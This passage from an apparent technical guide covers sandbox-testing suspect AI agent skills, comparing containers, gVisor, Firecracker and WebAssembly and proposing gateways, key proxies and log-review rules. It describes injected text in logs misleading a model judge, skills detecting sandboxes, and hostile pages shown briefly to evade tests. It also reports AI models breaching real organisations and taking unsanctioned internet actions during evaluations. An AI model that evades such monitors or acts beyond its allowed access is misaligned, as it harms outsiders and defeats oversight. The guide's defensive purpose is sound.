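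ClawHub has since added NVIDIA's analysis tool, but blocking a skill on one marketplace doesn't remove every copy. Trend Micro found that malicious skills taken down from ClawHub remained in ClawHub's GitHub repository and on other skill sites.

### Fixed versions and content hashes

A user can pin a skill, which means accepting only the exact version that passed the check. Before loading a skill, the agent's software compares its content hash with the hash of the checked version and rejects the skill if they differ. This protects against an author who publishes a harmless skill and adds an attack in an update. The Hacker News recommends pinning skills and checking them again after every change.

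Pinning would not have stopped AIR, because the hash covered only the skill's files. To cover the documentation too, the user would have to save a copy with the skill, pin that copy, and do the same for any software the documentation tells the agent to install. That works for a small skill with stable instructions, but a skill that fetches live data cannot work from a saved copy, and saved documentation becomes outdated when the real software changes.

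Frameworks, unlike skills, need to be kept up to date. Users who let Claude Code update itself received the fixes for the trust-prompt flaws, while those who stayed on an old version remained exposed. But an update can change how the agent responds to a skill, as the Clawsights tests with two versions of Opus showed. A pinned skill may therefore need retesting when the model or framework changes, even though its files have not changed.

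### Repeated detonation

Rerunning a skill at intervals can detect a changed web page, which rescanning the skill's files cannot. If a tester runs the skill every seven days and the hostile page stays up, users are exposed for up to a week, or longer if the next run misses the attack. At SkillDetonate's speed of 153 seconds per skill, testing 10,700 skills every day would occupy about 19 machines around the clock and use about 150 million tokens a day. A large marketplace could afford this, but a 2 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 200 false alarms a day, many of them repeats.

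An attacker can make the hostile page hard to catch by showing it only briefly. If it is up for one hour a day, a run at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance of loading it, and 30 daily runs at random times have a 1 − (23/24)^30, or 72 per cent, chance of loading it at least once. The attacker could also show the page only to selected visitors, in which case the sandbox might never receive it.

A method that needs fewer runs is to record every outside page that a skill uses during its first run, check those pages daily, and run the skill in the sandbox again only if one changes. Ordinary edits to those pages would still trigger many unnecessary runs, and the method would miss changes to any page that the first run never reached.

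### Monitoring in use

A monitor on the user's computer can observe the agent when it receives the changed instructions. VirusTotal (2026) offers VT-sentinel, which watches the folders an OpenClaw agent uses and scans files as they appear. It can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs. To protect private prompts, by default it checks instruction files such as SKILL.md only by their hashes. A newly written malicious instruction file has no known hash, so this check would miss it.

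Other monitors record behaviour. Datadog Security Labs says its company's product uses eBPF, as SkillDetonate does, to link an agent's actions to later events, such as a script reading a credentials file and contacting an unexpected address. The product would record the script's actions even if it ran before the model saw the skill. Unit 42 recommends comparing each outside connection with the skill's documentation. In AIR's case, the connection to the documentation page would have passed that comparison, so the monitor would have needed to flag the script the agent then downloaded and ran.

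If a monitor on a working computer raises an alarm only after a script has sent out real credentials, the user has to find out which ones the script read and replace them before the thief uses them.

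## What can go wrong when hostile content is run in isolation

A sandbox test spares the tester this clean-up, because any stolen credentials are fake. But the test still gives a stranger's code access to a processor, a network connection and a paid account with a model provider. The code might break out of the sandbox, attack somebody else from inside it, or leave text in the logs that misleads whoever reads them.

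### Containers, gVisor, Firecracker and WebAssembly

Sandboxes differ mainly in whether a program's system calls are handled by the kernel of the host (the computer the sandbox runs on) or by a layer between the program and that kernel.

A program in a container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Linux restricts which files and processes the program can see and can filter its system calls, but a flaw in the kernel can let a hostile program escape these limits. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such a program as "one system call away from host compromise". gVisor competes with plain containers, so its developers have a reason to stress the risk, but such flaws do occur. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux bug that let a program take control of memory belonging to the system. Tight system call filters would help, but an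 agent that installs and runs arbitrary software needs a wide range of calls.

A container's isolation also depends on the program that starts it. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, which Docker uses by default, disclosed three flaws that could let an attacker escape the container completely, and released fixed versions. To exploit the flaws, an attacker needed some control over how the container was set up. A tester gives an attacker some of that control by building the container from a file supplied with the configuration, as many MCP server developers invite users to do.

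gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, does a kernel's job while running as an ordinary program on the host. It keeps its own list of processes and has its own network software. When it needs something from the host, it makes one of a limited set of system calls itself and never passes the program's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would normally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

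A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, which AWS developed for its cloud services, runs very small virtual machines using KVM, the virtualisation feature built into Linux. According to the design paper, *Firecracker*, it replaces QEMU, a general-purpose program with more than 1.4 million lines of code. This matters because a flaw in the code that simulates a disk or network card can let a program escape the virtual machine, and Firecracker simulates very few devices. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but its *Security Model* warns that simulating a device can be more complex than answering a system call.

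WebAssembly is a portable code format. A program called a runtime executes the code, which can reach only what the runtime gives it. SandScope, the MCP testing tool that Tan and colleagues built, can run WebAssembly programs with a few chosen environment variables, one data folder and, by default, no unrestricted network access.

| | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Speed | Compatibility |
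|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | The host, through one flaw in the kernel or in the program that starts containers | Close to normal | Almost all Linux software |
| gVisor | A limited set of system calls | The host, usually only if the attacker has two separate flaws | Normal for computation, slower for system calls, networking and small files | Most Linux software, unless it needs a kernel feature that gVisor lacks |
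| Firecracker | KVM and the program that simulates the hardware | The host, through a flaw in either | Starts in under 125 milliseconds | Fairly recent Linux kernels, with no graphics processors or direct use of hardware |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and whatever it grants | Anything the runtime's own process can reach | Depends on the runtime | Only software compiled for it or fitted with an adapter |

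WebAssembly suits small, self-contained tools better than it suits running a suspect skill to see what it does, because a coding agent needs a normal computer on which it can run shell commands and install packages. SandScope therefore runs unmodified MCP servers directly, and Tan and colleagues advise running them inside a sandbox such as Docker.

Speed is a weak reason to choose a plain container over the stronger options. AWS puts Firecracker's start-up time at under 125 milliseconds, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the 153 seconds SkillDetonate takes to test a skill. Firecracker adds under 5 MB of memory per machine, on top of what the machine's own kernel and the agent need. According to gVisor (2021), intercepting a system call takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for an ordinary call. A test with a million system calls would therefore take about 0.7 seconds longer. Installing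 a package with thousands of small files could add a longer delay, since gVisor's *Performance Guide* identifies file operations and networking as weak points. Most of the guide's measurements use an older way of intercepting calls that is much slower than the current default.

Compatibility matters because a malicious script that fails for lack of a kernel feature looks harmless in the log. According to gVisor's overview, reduced compatibility is one of the trade-offs of its design. Stronger isolation can therefore make a test miss more malicious configurations without anyone noticing. One check is to run a few known malicious skills in the new sandbox and confirm that the test still detects them.

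### Watching from outside the sandbox

The choice of isolation also affects what a monitor can record. Falco, a security monitor, normally observes system calls from the host's kernel, sometimes through eBPF, and it could not work with gVisor until its developers added support. SkillDetonate's eBPF layer would have a similar problem if a tester moved the agent into gVisor, because the host's kernel would receive mostly the Sentry's own calls, not the skill's. gVisor's replacement, described in its *Runtime Monitoring*, sends a record of the sandboxed program's system calls to a process outside the sandbox.

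The tester can keep SkillDetonate's design and run both the container and the eBPF monitor inside a virtual machine. The monitor then shares a kernel with the hostile code. If the code took over that kernel, it could falsify the monitor's records, though it would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. The tester can limit the damage by sending each record out of the virtual machine as soon as it is made and by recording network traffic from outside.

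### Openings that need no flaw

A sandbox can also expose the host if the tester sets it up badly. gVisor has a command for quick trials that, by default, lets the program read every file on the host. The documentation warns against using it for security testing. A skill run that way could read the tester's real SSH keys, despite the two kernels between them. Sharing a home folder with a container would also let the skill read any keys stored there.

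Hostile content can also attack services on the host or the local network. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that an attacker doesn't need to escape a container if the host runs a vulnerable service that the container can reach. On a rented cloud machine, an internal address may supply temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account to any program that requests them. Blocking the internet but not these addresses would help protect outsiders, but could still leave the tester's account exposed.

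None of the four methods fully protects against side channels, in which one program infers another's data from traces left in shared hardware such as the processor. gVisor relies on the host and the hardware for this protection, and its *Security Model* describes a processor flaw that virtual machines could exploit against each other. Keeping the host updated helps, but running tests on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing is more reliable.

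### The network dilemma

Isolating a sandbox from its host does not protect other machines on the internet. If the sandbox has live network access, hostile content that cannot escape it can still send spam or attack a stranger's server.

Many configurations do nothing when the network is turned off. A skill that downloads its harmful script cannot get it, a skill that depends on an online service stops with an error, and an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers cannot start. "No network" therefore usually means that the sandbox can connect only to the model.

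Simulated services restore some of the missing behaviour. A fake server that accepts any message can reveal many thefts. A more specific imitation, such as a weather service that returns a believable forecast, lets the skill continue to its next step. But each imitation takes work to build and may contain errors that stop the attack. It also cannot supply the second program that the attacker's server would have sent.

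Live internet access reveals the most, because the agent receives whatever instructions are online that day and a downloaded program can contact its operator. But this access exposes other people to whatever the program does next. The agent's actions also have real effects, so a skill that uses a working account to post messages or place orders will send real ones.

SkillDetonate uses live access, and Ji and colleagues rely on its data markers to prevent real theft. This works well for the files they designate as sensitive, because a thief would receive a worthless marker such as #data1.

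Markers don't help with traffic that carries no secret. If a skill downloads a program that probes other computers for weaknesses, the probes are real and come from the tester's address. SkillDetonate's policies do not block the probes; they only turn recorded events into findings. Each test can last up to 900 seconds, so a program that made 100 connection attempts per second could make 90,000, and the correct verdict of "malicious" would come too late for the people whose computers were probed. The simulated services that Ji and colleagues recommend for future systems would remove most of this danger.

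Telling the agent to be careful does not replace network controls. The cautious agent in *The Devil Wears Markdown* skips only the steps it recognises as harmful. If it misjudges a bundled script as safe and runs it, the agent's prompt cannot affect what the script does.

Two cases from 2026 show that agents in test environments can reach real systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs. Neither case was a test of a hostile configuration, so we cannot infer from them how often running one would harm outsiders. But a tester who runs malware has less reason to trust the contents of the sandbox than those evaluators had, and at least as much reason to check that it is isolated.

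A staged test can recover part of what live access would show:

1. The first run uses only simulated services. The log shows which outside pages and files the configuration requested.
2. The tester decides which of these are needed, and downloads them once from a separate machine that does not open or execute them.
3. A gateway outside the sandbox serves the saved copies in a second run, so the agent receives the real instructions without contacting their author.
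4. If the second run requests something new, the tester can repeat the procedure.

In AIR's demonstration, this method would have captured the hostile page if the tester had downloaded it while it was online. The method fails if the attacker's server sends something different to the tester's machine, and it cannot reproduce a long exchange between a program and its operator. Each stage also needs a person's time, so a marketplace could use the method only for selected skills.

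The gateway must sit outside the sandbox, where a hostile script cannot change its rules. It should also answer domain lookups itself, because a forwarded lookup passes the name to the server responsible for that domain, and a script can send data out in the name even when every other connection fails. Before each test, a harmless program inside the sandbox should try to reach an outside address, the local network and the host. If any attempt succeeds, the test should not start.

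### The key the agent needs

A sandbox can use fake AWS keys and passwords, but the agent needs a real model key because the model provider will reject a fake one. The simplest arrangement puts this key, the only valuable secret in the sandbox, alongside the canaries in an environment variable or settings file, where a malicious script would look.

A proxy outside the sandbox solves most of this problem. The agent gets a placeholder key that works only with the proxy and only during that test, so a stolen copy is useless anywhere else. The proxy checks the placeholder, replaces it with the real key and forwards the request to the provider. The placeholder also serves as a canary, since it should appear only in traffic to the proxy.

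This would have exposed the flaw that let a project's settings file make Claude Code send its API key to an attacker. The redirected request would have gone to the gateway with the placeholder in it, and a search for that string would have found it. The proxy also helps with a gap in *MalSkillBench*, which excludes traffic to the model provider from its analysis. The proxy lets only requests with the real key reach the provider, so a script cannot send data to an attacker's account there.

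A hostile script can still run up a bill by sending its own requests through the proxy, but a spending limit caps the loss. SkillDetonate uses an average of 14,100 tokens per skill, so a limit of 100,000 would allow about seven times that amount. A test that reaches the limit needs review, because either the task was unusually long or something other than the agent was using the model.

Even with the proxy, the model provider receives everything in the model's context, including text from the configuration, so test tasks should contain no real customer data or unpublished code.

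### Files and caches that outlast a test

Testers often share a package cache between sandboxes to avoid downloading the same software repeatedly. If a malicious skill can write to that cache, it can replace a package that the next sandbox will install. The next skill tested may then appear to steal credentials, or the altered package may end up on a computer used for real work that shares the cache. An agent's memory files, a shared project folder and a container image saved after a test can carry changes forward in the same way.

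The remedy is to start every test from a clean image and destroy the sandbox afterwards. Sandboxes can still share a cache if they can only read it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the container receives the skill's source as read-only files and works on a copy, so the skill cannot alter the version the researchers will examine later. The researchers also compare snapshots of the agent's home folder and two temporary folders taken before and after the run. These folders include most of the places where the sandbox's ordinary user can write. A skill that gained administrator rights could leave changes elsewhere, which is another reason to discard the whole sandbox.

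Some attacks need more than one session. A skill may plant an instruction in the agent's memory in one session and rely on it in a later one, so a tester who wipes the sandbox after each session will never see the result. The tester should keep the same sandbox for as many sessions as it takes to test one configuration, and no longer. A control run without the skill needs a second copy of the original image, because removing the skill from the used sandbox would leave its planted instructions behind.

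### Hostile text in the logs

A log of a hostile run contains text written by the attacker, such as file names, web addresses and anything a script prints. If a language model reads the log to decide what happened, that text may influence its conclusion. Suppose the weather skill's script prints a line saying that the security team has approved all traffic to webhook.site. A person would ask why a weather script was printing an approval for its own traffic, but a model might treat the line as background information and report that the transfer was authorised.

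Ji and colleagues cite several studies in which injected text deceived models meant to act as guards. The system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* leaves the verdict to language models. It separates what the agent claimed from what the system records show, which removes one source of confusion, but the researchers did not test it against skills designed to mislead those models.

The tester can keep a model's help without giving it the last word:

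- Fixed rules look for the most serious events first, such as a canary in an outgoing message. The model may add a warning but may not cancel one.
- The model receives a table of events with the file, process and destination in separate fields. It sees free text only where it needs it, marked as untrusted.
- The model that reads the log has no tools, network access or credentials, so text that does steer it can produce only a bad report.

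The first of these measures lets a model add warnings but not remove them, so false alarms remain. It would not have prevented the false alarm over research-lookup, for example, which came from the language models. A person has to review such cases, which is slower but safer than letting text from a suspect skill influence whether that skill is cleared.

The last measure is the most important, because a coding agent is convenient for summarising a long log. If the tester opens the log with the agent they use every day, the attacker's text leaves the sandbox without a kernel exploit and reaches an agent with access to real files and credentials.

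### What the attacker learns from a test

If the sandbox has a live connection, the attacker can see when somebody ran the skill and from what address. If the address belongs to a security company or a marketplace, the attacker can guess that the skill is being tested. An attacker who puts a different link in each copy can also tell which copy the tester ran. The attacker might then take down the hostile page, send harmless content to that address, or change the skill before anyone reports it.

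Canaries can also reveal the test. An attacker who tries a live AWS key and finds it has no permissions may conclude that it was bait. SkillDetonate's markers are easier to recognise, and they reach the attacker through its direct connection. If the test uses inert canaries and a simulated server instead, the attacker receives neither the connection nor the key.

If the tester needs to contact a real server, the connection should come from an address with no visible link to the organisation. An attacker may still suspect a test if the address belongs to a hosting company, since such addresses are easy to identify. The tester should save the first reply because the server may not send another.

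A skill may also detect the sandbox and behave differently under test. For example, gVisor's simulated kernel log begins with "Starting gVisor". An ordinary virtual machine running a normal Linux kernel is less distinctive, and since many programmers work on virtual machines, an attacker who avoided all of them would lose some real victims. Ji and colleagues add that a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox. The agent's instructions should therefore not mention a test, though this conflicts with the cautious prompt in *The Devil Wears Markdown*.

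### Responsibility for outgoing attacks

If a skill attacks another computer during a test, the victim's logs will show the tester's address. Someone else wrote the attack, but the tester chose to run suspect code with a network connection. Whether the tester is liable depends on the country and the circumstances. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers some reckless acts as well as intentional ones. A tester who expected an attack and let it leave the sandbox would be in a weaker legal position than one whose reasonable precautions had failed. The tester's internet or hosting company may also close the account, even if the tester is not liable.

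Blocking outgoing traffic avoids nearly all of this. An organisation that needs live tests should get legal advice and the hosting company's written permission before testing. It should limit the number and type of connections, and have somebody watching who can cut them off. It should keep the traffic records, which may be the only way to show what left the sandbox. Testers should not log in to an attacker's server with a password found in a skill, even to collect evidence, because the server may belong to another victim.

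### A minimum set-up

One person with a spare computer can build the following set-up, and a marketplace could run many copies of it. It uses simulated services, and its only live route to the internet is through the model proxy.

| Part | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A separate, updated computer with no personal files or logged-in accounts | If everything else fails, the attacker finds little of value |
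| Isolation | A disposable virtual machine with a container inside it | A kernel flaw that breaks the container still leaves the attacker inside the virtual machine |
| User account | No administrator rights for the agent | A script has a harder time switching off the monitor |
| Configuration | A read-only original and a working copy | The tester can compare what arrived with what the skill changed |
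| Limits | Fixed memory and disk space, and 15 minutes per session | A run cannot fill the disk or mine cryptocurrency all night |
| Network | One connection, to a gateway outside the virtual machine that answers all requests and lookups itself | Thefts become visible without reaching anybody |
| Boundary check | Attempts to reach the internet, the host and the local network before each test | A mistake in the settings stops the test before hostile code runs |
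| Model access | A proxy with a placeholder key and a spending limit | The real key never enters the sandbox |
| Decoys | Fresh canary credentials in the usual places, plus any key the task requires | A match identifies the secret and the run |
| Records | System calls, file changes and traffic, copied out of the machine as they occur | The skill cannot delete evidence that has already left |
| Verdict | Fixed rules first, then a person, with a model only to add warnings | Text in the log cannot clear the skill |
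| Clean-up | Destruction of the virtual machine after the last session | Nothing carries over to the next test |

The virtual machine and the gateway take the most work to set up. To save effort, a tester could use an ordinary virtual machine instead of Firecracker, whose small size matters mainly when running hundreds of tests at once. Replacing the gateway with a normal internet connection would save more time, but it would remove the only part of the set-up that protects other people.

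If a configuration does nothing because a service is missing, the tester can simulate the service and run it again. If it still does nothing, the result is unresolved. If the configuration is a weather skill, for example, a user who can get forecasts elsewhere can then reject it without giving it network access to find out what it would have done.
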